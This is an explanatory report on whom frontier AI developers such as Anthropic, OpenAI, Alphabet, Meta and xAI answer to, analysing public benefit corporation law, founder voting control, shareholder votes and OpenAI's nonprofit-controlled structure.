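# To whom is a frontier AI developer accountable: investors, citizens, the state or humanity

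## What accountability means for an AI company, and the law it rests on

A frontier AI developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Only a handful of firms do this, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and Google's parent company, Alphabet. Like any business, they must satisfy investors and keep up with rivals, but several also claim a purpose wider than profit. Anthropic states its purpose as the responsible development of advanced AI "for the long-term benefit of humanity" in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before it sells shares to the public. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes similar aims at OpenAI and xAI, ranging from AI safety to a better collective understanding of the universe.

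Humanity cannot hold any of these companies to such a promise. It owns no shares and so elects no directors, it cannot sue, and no company owes it a report. Founders, investors, trustees, foundations and governments hold those powers instead, in a mix that varies by company. Whether a promise to humanity has any force depends on which of them can insist on it, and on whether they would still want to when it costs money.

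### Accountability, principals and capture

In everyday speech, "accountable" can describe almost any good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower meaning. He defined accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

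That definition excludes several things that companies and governments call accountability. A developer that publishes a safety report is being transparent, but no particular body has to read the report, question it or act on it. A developer that surveys the public before it writes its rules is consulting people, but accountability concerns what somebody has already done. Control is broader than accountability because it includes orders and bonus schemes, which steer conduct without anyone having to justify anything. The consequences that accountability involves can be mild. Bovens counts fines and criminal sentences, but also a veto, a call for someone's resignation or an uncomfortable appearance before television cameras. The forum need not impose them itself, as when an ombudsman exposes a failure and leaves parliament to act on it.

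Bovens had the institutions of the European Union in mind, and his idea needs some adjustment to fit a company. In a parliamentary democracy, voters delegate power to representatives, who delegate to ministers, who delegate to civil servants, and each group answers to the one that delegated to it. A company has a similar chain, with shareholders in place of voters. The principal is the person or body on whose behalf another, the agent, is meant to act. The principal and the forum are often the same body, but a court can judge a minister without being the minister's principal. An AI developer with a public mission is an odd case because the principal it names, humanity, is not a forum, and the forums that do exist have interests of their own.

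Large organisations are harder to hold to account because of what Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Researchers, a safety team, executives and a board committee may all take part in a decision to release a model, so an outsider may be unable to identify any one person who accepted a risk. There is also a problem of many eyes, because investors, customers, regulators and courts apply different standards and would not all judge a delayed release alike.

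Capture happens when an institution serves the interests of a narrower group instead of its stated purpose. That group may be investors, founders, staff, officials or even the overseers meant to prevent capture. In *Using Experience Smartly to Ensure a Better Future*, Strine (2025) describes two routes to capture, drawing on his long experience judging company disputes, most recently as chief justice of Delaware. Inside the company, large institutional investors press managers for immediate returns under threat of replacement, although the people whose savings they manage also suffer, as workers, consumers and taxpayers, when companies push costs onto society. Outside it, American companies have spent heavily on politics since the Supreme Court's *Citizens United* decision of 2010, mostly, in Strine's account, to get regulation that favours them. His evidence is historical (tobacco, asbestos,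 opioids, leaded petrol), and he does not measure investor pressure at any AI developer. Still, it gives some support to his advice to rely on enforced rules and liability rather than the good intentions of whoever is developing a new technology for profit.

### How control of a company works

In an American company, the shareholders elect a board of directors, which hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the largest decisions. In start-ups, this arrangement favours the financiers. Fan and Nguyen explain that venture capital firms, which buy stakes in young companies, usually insist on board seats and on preferred shares, whose holders are paid before other shareholders. They cite one lawsuit in which such a firm had come to own more than 65% of a start-up, and another in which the founder of NetScaler ended up with 3% of the company.

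Founders who want the money without that outcome use share classes. An ordinary share carries both a vote and a claim on profits, but a company's charter (its founding document, formally the certificate of incorporation) can separate the two. Suppose a company has 100 shares, of which the founders own ten with ten votes each and the public owns ninety with one vote each. The founders then cast 100 of the 190 votes, about 53%, and collect 10% of any dividend. This makes them the controlling shareholder, meaning a holder with enough votes to decide shareholder resolutions alone, whatever its share of the profits.

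Anthropic separates voting power from claims on profits more completely, so a list of its investors would not show who controls it. Its Class N shares carry the same claim on profits as its ordinary Class A shares but almost no votes, and strategic business partners hold most of them. A single Class F share, which belongs to a company the co-founders set up, carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters and no claim on profits.

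Directors owe a fiduciary duty, which is a legal duty to act with care and loyalty for someone else or for a stated purpose, so they do not simply take orders from the people who elected them. In an ordinary Delaware company, they owe this duty to the corporation and its shareholders. Care roughly means that directors inform themselves before they decide, and loyalty means that they do not put their own interests first. Courts rarely second-guess directors who have done both, so an ordinary board could hold back a product for safety testing if it could connect the delay to the company's long-run value.

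The duty to shareholders constrains a board much more tightly when somebody offers to buy the company. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gives the example of Twitter's sale to Elon Musk in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above the valuation by the board's advisers that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duty by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum. Directors with a legal obligation to a wider purpose would have had more room to refuse.

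Holding a company to its purpose requires some of five powers: to appoint directors, to remove them, to sue, to see information and to change the rules. A right to sue is little use to someone who cannot find out what the board decided. A body that can appoint directors but not remove them has little recourse if it chose badly. Whoever can amend the charter can often take away the other four powers, so the power to change the rules is the first to look for. In an ordinary company the shareholders hold all five in some measure, but they share the power to change the rules with the board, since a Delaware charter amendment normally begins with a proposal from the directors. Employees, customers and the public hold none of the five unless a contract, a statute or a special share confers one. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects a majority of the company's directors, is an attempt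 to confer one through a special share.

### Delaware's public benefit corporation

Delaware's company law governs many of the largest American businesses. In 2013 the state created the public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must weigh more than profit. Anthropic and OpenAI are both PBCs, while xAI had Nevada's version of this status but gave it up. Delaware's rules are in sections 361 to 368 of the Delaware Code, in the subchapter *Public Benefit Corporations*.

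A PBC's charter must name at least one specific public benefit. Section 362 defines this broadly as a positive effect, or a reduction of negative effects, on one or more categories of people, communities or interests other than the stockholders as such. The effect may be artistic, medical, religious or technological, among other kinds. A company could satisfy the definition by helping a single town. If a charter includes a commitment to humanity, the founders chose to include it and decided how precisely to word it.

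Section 365 then requires the board to manage the company in a way that balances the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the public benefit in the charter. It gives these interests no weights or order of priority. A board could let the public benefit decide nearly every hard case, or almost none, and still maintain that it had balanced all three.

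The law also strongly protects directors when somebody disputes the balance they struck. Directors owe no duty to the people who are supposed to benefit, so a person harmed by an AI system cannot sue them for neglecting the public benefit, though that person may still have claims under other laws, such as product liability. Directors satisfy their duty to stockholders if the decision was informed and disinterested and was "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". A decision has to be close to irrational to fail that last test. Owning company stock does not make a director an interested party unless the same holding would create a conflict in an ordinary company, so a director with $100 million in shares could vote to release a model early and still count as disinterested.

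Another clause protects directors from having to pay damages themselves. Delaware lets a company's charter exempt directors from damages for careless decisions, but not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under section 365(c), a director without a conflict of interest who fails to strike the balance has committed neither, unless the charter provides otherwise. Those who write or amend the charter could provide otherwise if they wanted to put more pressure on directors to meet the duty.

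Section 366 requires a PBC to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on how it has promoted the public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board adopted to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of success. The board thus chooses the standards and assesses itself against them. A company may report more often, publish the statement or use an outside body's standard, but it doesn't have to. The model statute that many other states followed is stricter, requiring a yearly public report that applies a third party's standard. Murray's *An Early Report on Benefits Reports* compares it with Delaware's version.

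Only stockholders can sue over the balance, and section 367 requires them to own, alone or together, at least 2% of the company's shares. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the threshold is 2% or $2 million worth of stock, whichever is less. Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on 18 November 2026. The offering valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to AP's *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026), so 2% would have been about $30 billion and the $2 million threshold applies. At the offering price, that is about 24,100 shares, which 241 people could reach together with 100 shares each.

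Going public therefore makes this barrier much lower. For a private company the full 2% applies, and at a valuation in the hundreds of billions only a major investor would own that much. Once the company is public, a pension fund or a well-funded charity could sue, though an individual of ordinary means still could not sue alone. In a derivative suit, which a stockholder brings on the company's behalf, Delaware requires the plaintiff to have owned shares when the challenged decision was made, so a campaigner who buys stock after a reckless release cannot bring such a suit over it.

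Motive is a bigger obstacle than money. If a board sacrifices safety for profit, the people with the right to complain are the ones who profited. Some stockholders care about the mission, and some hold shares across the whole economy and would lose from a disaster that one company caused. They would still have to get past the test of informed and disinterested judgement, and they would be spending their own money on a benefit that goes mostly to strangers.

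### Leaving the form

A company can also stop being a PBC. Since 2020 this has required only what Delaware usually requires for a charter amendment, which is a proposal by the board and approval by holders of a majority of the voting shares, unless the charter sets a higher bar. Under the 2013 act, a PBC needed the approval of two-thirds of its shares to turn back into an ordinary company, and an ordinary company needed 90% to become a PBC. Legislators cut the 90% to two-thirds in 2015 and removed both special majorities in 2020.

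The 2020 amendments also removed appraisal rights. Under the Delaware General Assembly's original act, shareholders who objected to their company becoming a PBC could demand a buy-out at a price set by a court. Section 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had the heading "votes required; appraisal rights", but the present section deals only with mergers involving nonprofits. The amendments also specified that a director's ownership of stock is not in itself a conflict of interest, and extended the minimum shareholding required for derivative suits to all suits over how directors balance competing interests.

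The number of listed PBCs grew after the reform made it easier to become one, as its supporters had wanted. Before 2020 there was one, the education company Laureate, according to Kiplinger's *What Are Public Benefit Corporations (PBCs)?*; about a dozen listed companies then converted, and several private PBCs went public. But the reform also made it easier to stop being a PBC. Jens Dammann, a law professor at the University of Texas, points out in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024), on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, that a PBC can revert to an ordinary corporation through a simple charter amendment, and that under investor pressure it may drop its social goals without amending its charter at all. Delaware lets companies write stronger commitments into their charters. Without these, a controlling shareholder with the board's support can end PBC status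 at will, though a board that somebody else appoints can refuse to propose the change.

### Whether companies report and whether anyone enforces

Critics of public benefit corporations (PBCs) warn of "purpose washing", in which a company uses the label for public relations but carries on as before. *The Future or Fancy?*, an empirical study of PBCs, discusses this criticism. Published reports should be the easiest way to check for purpose washing, but Delaware requires PBCs to send their statements only to stockholders, so the lack of a public report doesn't show whether a company has complied.

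BBB National Programs' *Case Studies in Industry Self-Regulation* (2023) describes work by David Lucas of Syracuse University, who collected every annual benefit report that Minnesota's public benefit corporations filed from 2016 to 2022. Lucas chose Minnesota because it is the only US state that effectively enforces the reporting duty. In other states, then, compliance depends largely on the companies' willingness.

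A company can also file a report without giving a useful account. *Mandatory ambiguity* (2026) uses a language model to score the Minnesota reports up to 2024 on five dimensions of quality, following a scale designed by people. Companies certified by B Lab, a nonprofit that assesses firms' social and environmental performance, wrote longer and better reports, and the study attributes the difference to certification. Review by an outside body that can withhold a certificate seems to have improved reporting in a way that the state's filing requirement alone did not. Bracci (2025), in *Sustainable but Not Accountable?*, assessed the quality of benefit corporations' sustainability disclosures and also questioned whether the companies were accountable and whether mandatory reporting would make them so.

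It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI companies. Even the listed PBCs that Ortutay names, such as the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than Anthropic or OpenAI. A trillion-dollar company attracts more attention from journalists and analysts than a small Minnesota firm does, but it also has the resources to write a long report that commits it to nothing. The studies do suggest that companies report better when someone outside checks their reports, which Delaware law leaves optional.

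No well-known Delaware judgment holds that a PBC's directors balanced the competing interests wrongly. Directors may have behaved well, but such judgments would be missing even if they had not, because the legal standard protects directors, the law limits who may sue, and little information is public.

### The delay test

Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test will come if public benefit becomes costly. For example, a developer might finish a model that it expects to earn $2 billion in revenue a quarter, but its safety team has seen behaviour it cannot explain and asks for two quarters to investigate. If the company agrees, it forgoes $4 billion in revenue.

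The sums are realistic. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%. Two billion dollars would be about 12% of that revenue, and slightly more than the quarter's adjusted operating profit of roughly $1.8 billion. Such a company would survive the delay. Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion even before the IPO, and $4 billion is about 3% of that. But he also puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, and it would have to keep paying those bills while the model sat unused. A rival might release a comparable model in the meantime and keep the customers. Part of the $4 billion might only be delayed and part might be lost, but the test counts all of it as the cost of saying yes.

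In a PBC with no safeguards beyond the statute, the chief executive or the board can order the delay, while the safety team can only ask for it. If the chief executive wants to wait and the board does not, the board can insist on release or replace the chief executive. If the board wants to wait and the shareholders with most of the votes do not, they can elect different directors. The final say therefore belongs to whoever appoints and removes the board, even though the charter names a public benefit.

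The statute would protect the directors whichever way they decided. If they grant the two-quarter delay, a stockholder with $2 million in shares may sue them for neglecting profit. If they refuse and release the model at once, a stockholder who cares about safety may sue them for neglecting the public benefit. Either suit will probably fail if the directors studied the question and had no personal stake beyond their stock. PBC law usefully permits a board to be cautious but hardly obliges it to be. Directors who never looked at the safety team's findings would be in more danger because their decision would be uninformed, so a prudent board will at least hear the team out and keep a record that it did.

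Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, argues that companies should settle such matters before a launch is at stake. They should specify who can impose a pause, what evidence triggers it and who may override it, and anyone who overrides it should record the reasons before the release. They should also set clear consequences for managers who bypass the safeguard. Before the board approves a launch, Sharma would have the chief financial officer model a 90-day delay to find out whether using the safeguard would cause a financial crisis. The delay in the test is about twice as long as Sharma's 90 days. The PBC statute requires none of these measures.

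People outside the company might never learn of the safety team's request. A listed company has to publish its finances and answer analysts' questions, and Gadinis expects this to bring out much more information than a private company gives. But investors mostly ask about what moves the share price, and $4 billion is less than 0.3% of the value of a $1.5 trillion company. The PBC statement may arrive two years later, goes only to stockholders and follows standards that the board chose. It could lawfully omit a request that the directors considered and rejected.

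## Alphabet, Meta and xAI: developers controlled by their founders

Alphabet, Meta and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, all sell shares to the public, but at each company one or two founders have enough votes to choose the board. Those founders therefore have the final say over whether to delay an AI release. Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a board that represents "the balanced, best interests of the shareholders as a whole". Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, can elect every member of that board without anyone else's support.

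### Votes and ownership

Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten and its Class C shares carry none. In April 2026 Page held 27.4% of the votes and Brin 25.3%, nearly all through Class B shares. Together they held 52.7%, but neither has a majority alone, so outside shareholders would decide a vote if the two disagreed. Their Class B shares make up about 6% of all Alphabet's shares, a figure that excludes any Class C shares they own. Investors campaigning for equal votes put the founders' whole stake at about 11% in *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, a page run by PRI, a network of investors.

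Alphabet pays its staff in Class C shares, and its shareholders approved another 200 million in June 2026, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), a data vendor's analysis. Each new Class C share slightly reduces the founders' portion of the profits but not their portion of the votes.

Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive. He has about 61% of the votes and 14% of the economic interest, according to NorthStar Asset Management (2026), an investment firm that has asked Meta to give every share one vote.

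Elon Musk's xAI bought the social network X in March 2025, and SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) accounts for both purchases as deals between "entities under common control", because Musk controlled both the buyer and the seller. SpaceX then sold shares to the public in June. Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the sale (investingLive, 2026). SpaceX expected him to hold 82.3% afterwards if the banks running the sale took up their option on extra shares, and it later announced that they had (SpaceX, 2026). He held 42% of the equity before the sale, according to Fortune (2026), and the sale will have slightly reduced that share.

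| Company | Founders in control | Share of votes | Share of equity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin | 52.7% | about 11% |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | about 61% | 14% |
| SpaceX, including xAI | Elon Musk | 82.3% | 42% before the public offering |

SpaceX's rules protect its founder more than his share of the votes alone would. Class B shareholders elect a majority of the board on their own, so Musk could keep control of the board even with less than half of all votes. Only a vote of the Class B shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. In a letter described by Fortune, overseers of investment funds pointed out that Musk can lose his job only by voting against himself. According to New Space Economy (2026), shareholders must also resolve disputes through arbitration rather than jury trials or class actions, and they need $1 million of stock or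 a 3% stake to submit a proposal.

### How a majority of outside shareholders loses a vote

In May 2024 Meta's shareholders voted on a proposal for a yearly report on the risks to the company and to public welfare from misinformation produced by generative AI. The investment firm Arjuna Capital and two campaign groups, Open MIC and Ekō, supported the proposal. Meta would also have had to explain how it planned to address those risks and measure its success. Meta urged shareholders to vote against the proposal. Open MIC's *Majority of Independent Shareholders Support More Disclosure, Accountability at META* reports that Institutional Shareholder Services, which advises large investors on how to vote, recommended voting for it.

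Meta's *Form 8-K* (2024) reports 838,763,123 votes for the proposal and 4,175,425,461 against, so 16.7% of these votes supported it. Meta does not publish results by class of share, but anyone can estimate them. The Class B shares at the meeting carried 3,448,102,660 votes. If all of those went against the proposal, everyone else cast 727,322,801 votes against it and 838,763,123 for it, which is 53.6% support, the same percentage Open MIC reports. The true figure would be lower if any Class B holder voted for the proposal.

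The outside shareholders could not have passed the resolution even if they had all voted for it. They cast about 1.57 billion of the 5.01 billion votes for or against, so their unanimous support would have amounted to 31%. Even if the resolution had passed, Meta would not have had to write the report, because it was advisory.

Board elections work the same way. In May 2026 Meta's shareholders re-elected the director John Elkann with 82.7% of the vote. Excluding Zuckerberg's votes, Elkann received only 44.6%, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. He had attended at least 70% of his meetings in 2025, while most of his colleagues had attended at least 75%.

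Some proposals would have failed even without the founders' votes. A similar misinformation proposal at Alphabet in 2024 won 45.7% of the independent vote, just short of a majority, according to Open MIC's *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024). Support was weaker for a 2026 proposal at Meta, which asked for a report on how the company oversees the data used in AI. It received about 504 million votes in favour and 4.45 billion against, according to Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). Corpgov estimates that the votes in favour were about a third of those outside Zuckerberg's control.

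At Alphabet's 2026 meeting, an estimated 37.6% of the votes outside Class B supported a report on AI data and 28.6% supported one on AI-generated misinformation. Only 11.5% supported adding AI oversight to the audit committee's charter. Alphabet opposed that proposal, citing in part the Risk and Compliance Committee it had created in October 2025, which met once that year.

An estimated 95.9% of the same outside shareholders at Alphabet and 85.2% at Meta supported one vote per share in 2026. If they got it, control would pass largely to institutional investors, whom Strine criticises for demanding immediate returns. Their votes on the AI proposals give little reason to expect them to insist on more caution than the founders do, though some may have rejected the proposals because they disliked the wording or thought existing reports sufficient.

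### DeepMind's attempt to win independence

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory that Google bought in 2014, tried to negotiate limits on its owner's power. The Economist reported in 2019 that the two companies had signed an agreement before the sale to set up an ethics board with authority over DeepMind's most powerful future technology. DeepMind's founders then spent years seeking a more independent legal structure. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that they did so because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build.

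Business Insider described the plan in more detail later that year. DeepMind's leaders told staff in 2017 that the company would become a "global interest company", a name they had invented. They later pursued becoming a company limited by guarantee, a British legal form that has no shareholders and that many charities use. Alphabet would have kept funding the laboratory and received an exclusive licence to its technology, provided it did not use the technology for weapons or surveillance. A review board of Google executives, DeepMind executives and outsiders would have overseen the arrangement. One person who had seen a list of possible members told Business Insider that Barack Obama was on it.

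Google ended the talks in 2021. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review their work instead. Google did not publicly explain its decision in any detail, but it had obvious reasons to refuse. It owned DeepMind outright and paid for its losses, which came to about £477 million in 2019, and the plan would have turned a laboratory it controlled into a supplier that could refuse its requests. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI research group, Google Brain.

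DeepMind's founders had the most bargaining power before they sold the company. After the sale, Alphabet could appoint and dismiss DeepMind's directors, see its accounts and change its rules, while DeepMind could only ask for independence. Page and Brin controlled enough votes to withstand any shareholder revolt over a spin-off, which made it easier for Alphabet to grant that independence but gave it no reason to do so. Alphabet's directors would still have needed to justify a spin-off as good for the company.

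### How xAI gave up its public benefit status

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a Nevada benefit corporation, the state's version of a PBC. The Decoder reported that its stated purpose was to "create a material positive impact on society and the environment". Nevada law required an outsider to assess xAI's progress every year and the company to publish a report, so on paper xAI had a stricter duty to report than a Delaware PBC.

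The company ended that status in May 2024 without announcing it. Musk was then suing OpenAI for allegedly abandoning its charitable mission. The public learned of the change in August 2025, when CNBC reported on corporate records that the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had uncovered. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* gives the same account. A summary of CNBC's report on Dailymotion adds that xAI never published the impact reports expected of it, and that Musk's lawyer still described the company as a PBC in court filings in May 2025.

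The nonprofit accused xAI of using the status for publicity. The company may have had an innocent reason for dropping it, such as simpler paperwork before a merger, but it did not explain the change publicly at the time. For fifteen months, people who relied on xAI's stated purpose did not know that it no longer had legal force. As with a Delaware PBC, the society that was supposed to benefit had no say in the change.

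### The arguments over founder control

Supporters of founder control value it mainly as protection from impatient investors. When Google went public in 2004, Page and Brin wrote to prospective shareholders that outside pressure too often leads companies to give up long-term projects to improve the next quarter's results. Alphabet's board still defends the share structure by saying that it allows "strategic flexibility".

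A founder with voting control can keep his job through a steep fall in the share price, as Mark Zuckerberg did at Meta. According to the company's proxy statement (Meta, 2026), $100 invested in Meta at the end of 2020 was worth $44 at the end of 2022 and $243 at the end of 2025. A chief executive without Zuckerberg's votes might have lost the job in 2022. Shareholders who stayed did recover, but $100 invested in the group of companies that Meta uses for comparison grew to $445 over the same five years, so it is hard to say that his security made them richer. The episode is also evidence of patience in pursuit of profit, and a founder may be less patient about a safety problem when fixing it would earn nothing.

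Founder control also reduces the problem of many hands, because it is clear who is responsible for a major decision at Meta or SpaceX. However, accountability in Bovens's sense requires a forum to which that person must answer. Legislators can summon Zuckerberg to a hearing and newspapers can criticise him, but Meta's other shareholders lack the power to dismiss him that shareholders have in an ordinary company.

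NorthStar Asset Management blames this security for what it calls "a sustained pattern of governance failures" at Meta. NorthStar was campaigning for votes when it wrote that, and companies without controlling founders have scandals too. A simpler objection is that founders make decisions mostly with other people's money. If Zuckerberg spent $10 billion on a project that turned out to be worthless, he would lose about $1.4 billion through his 14% stake, and the other shareholders would lose the remaining $8.6 billion. Other shareholders would also bear 86% of the cost of a safety delay, so caution costs him less too.

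A founder's goals may also differ from those of investors and the public. In January 2026 SpaceX granted Musk a billion shares that he will receive in stages if the company meets market-value targets and establishes a permanent colony of at least a million people on Mars. Some investors share the ambition to settle Mars, but it has little to do with whether xAI's models are safe. The market-value targets reward growth.

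Finally, neither Meta nor Alphabet has set a date on which the founders' extra votes expire. The equal-voting proposal at Alphabet asked the company to phase them out over seven years. A founder who is careful at 40 may be reckless at 60, or may leave the shares to heirs whom nobody chose for their judgement. Founder control protects an AI company from capture by its investors, but it does not protect the public if the founder pursues a narrow interest of their own. Outsiders have to trust the founder's character without being able to examine it.

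### What still restrains a founder

Founders with a majority of votes still have to obey securities law. A listed company must disclose its finances and main risks truthfully, and investors whom it misleads can seek damages. SpaceX's arbitration rule weakens the threat of such suits. Meta limits the damages its directors and officers can owe as far as Delaware allows, and warns in its proxy statement that this may discourage shareholders from suing. Securities law protects investors from deception more than it protects the public from a dangerous model. A company could release models quickly and accept the risks, provided it disclosed this.

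Lenders and new investors have more influence over a company that needs cash. SpaceX lost $4.27 billion on revenue of $4.69 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026), and cannot sustain losses of that size indefinitely without outside money. Alphabet generated $164.7 billion in cash from its operations in 2025 and invested $91.4 billion in data centres and other equipment, so it depends much less on outside funding. Lenders mainly want repayment, so they may ask about a safety risk that could bankrupt the borrower but have less reason to ask about one that would mostly harm other people.

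Large customers can threaten to leave. Anthropic, an xAI competitor, pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power. That is $15 billion a year, equal to about 80% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue. Semafor reports that the US government accounts for about a fifth of SpaceX's business. Either customer could put pressure on Musk that no small shareholder could, but both depend on what SpaceX sells them, and neither has to use its influence to make xAI's models safer.

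Skilled staff can leave too, and rivals compete to hire them. In 2025 the median employee earned $388,200 at Meta and $310,826 at Alphabet. By February 2026 half of xAI's twelve co-founders had left, for varied reasons that they did not always explain. Departures can slow a company down and alert outsiders to a problem, but they can also leave behind a workforce less inclined to object.

Regulators can act against a company without its founder's consent. In January 2026, after users of xAI's chatbot Grok had made sexualised images of real people without their permission, Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot and Britain's media regulator opened an investigation. X then restricted the image feature. Governments acted within weeks, but only after the harm had happened and become public. They would not have responded the same way to a safety team's private doubts about an unreleased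 model.

### The delay test

Suppose the safety team at each company asks for the two-quarter delay, which would cost $4 billion in revenue. That is about 1% of Alphabet's revenue in 2025 and 2% of Meta's, but 21% of SpaceX's. Alphabet and Meta could easily afford it. The delay would add to SpaceX's losses, although its satellite internet business, Starlink, is profitable enough to support the AI division for a while.

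At Alphabet, a request for a delay would go first to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, and a board on which seven of the ten directors are independent. The founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, could overrule them by electing other directors, but only if the two agreed. At Meta and SpaceX, the request would go to a chief executive who is also the chairman and controlling shareholder. None of the three companies is a public benefit corporation, so the directors would have to justify a delay as good for the company's long-run value.

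If Zuckerberg or Musk agreed to delay the release, investors could complain and sell their shares, but they could not force him to go ahead. An ordinary chief executive who gave up $4 billion would have less protection from investors. If Zuckerberg or Musk refused, the safety team could appeal to the directors, who would know that he could replace them. Members of the team could then resign, or take their concerns to a regulator or the press. Unless a regulator already had the legal power to stop the launch, the founder would release the model on the day he chose.

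## OpenAI: a nonprofit foundation that appoints the company's board

A charity controls the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, as founders do at Meta and SpaceX. The OpenAI Foundation appoints every director of the company, although it owned only about 26% of the shares when the present structure took effect in October 2025. The foundation's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity.

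OpenAI had no shareholders when Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and others founded it as a Delaware nonprofit in December 2015. Altman, now its chief executive, said in 2017 that OpenAI wanted to be accountable only to humanity, a remark campaigners later quoted in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*. In practice the directors answered mostly to one another because, as Fried and Reiter (2026) explain in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, only board members could elect and remove directors.

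### The capped-profit company

The directors soon concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they wanted. In 2019 they moved the staff and research into a new for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money, though the nonprofit's board still controlled it. Microsoft invested $1 billion that year and later committed up to $13 billion.

Investors in the subsidiary could receive at most a fixed multiple of what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times, so a $1 million investment could return at most $100 million. OpenAI also reserved governance of AGI for the nonprofit and excluded AGI from Microsoft's rights to its technology. It warned investors that they might lose everything and would be wise to regard their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

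The nonprofit's directors had full legal control of a business that depended on investors' money. They could put the mission ahead of profit in every decision, from research to pricing, and investors could not vote them out.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023 the board had six members: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. On 17 November Sutskever and the outside directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him from the board, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. In a deposition for Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever said he had given the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying.

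The board had the legal right to do this. Microsoft, which held 49% of the subsidiary by Fried and Reiter's account, heard about it only moments before the public did. When Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die, one of them replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. That answer was defensible because the directors owed their duty to the nonprofit's purpose, not to the subsidiary's investors.

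Altman nevertheless returned as chief executive within five days. More than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Microsoft had offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and anyone who followed them. It already supplied OpenAI's computing power and had a licence to its technology, so it could have rebuilt much of the business. Employees also had money at stake. The investment firm Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of their shares at a valuation of around $86 billion, and nobody would pay that price for a company whose staff had gone. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed.

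The people who forced the reversal could not remove a director, but they could take the company's value elsewhere and leave the board in control of very little. Nobody can say how much of the staff's revolt came from the share sale, from loyalty to Altman or from anger at directors who barely explained themselves. The board kept Sutskever's memo private and never gave employees a specific safety decision to defend. A board that asked for a six-month delay and published its reasons might have found more support.

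Fried and Reiter argue that the directors harmed their own cause, because many of OpenAI's most safety-minded researchers eventually left to start potential competitors. Some might have left anyway, but the board had less influence over Altman after the crisis than before.

### How two attorneys general kept the nonprofit in control

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. A public benefit corporation would run the business, while the nonprofit would own a minority stake and pay for charitable work in health care, education and science. Press reports valued the stake at about $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) calculates that this was between 9% and 19% of the company, depending on the valuation.

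OpenAI needed to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it operates. A charity has no owners to object if its directors sell its assets for too little, so American states have their attorneys general protect charitable property. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes Attorney General Kathy Jennings as the legal representative of the nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". Of all the officials and investors with power over a frontier AI developer, she comes closest to being a forum, in Bovens's sense, that acts for humanity, the principal OpenAI names.

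Jennings began her review in October 2024 and hired lawyers and a financial adviser to examine the plan. In May 2025, after pressure from her and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. It completed the revised plan on 28 October 2025. Jennings stated that she did not object, and Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding (California Attorney General, 2025).

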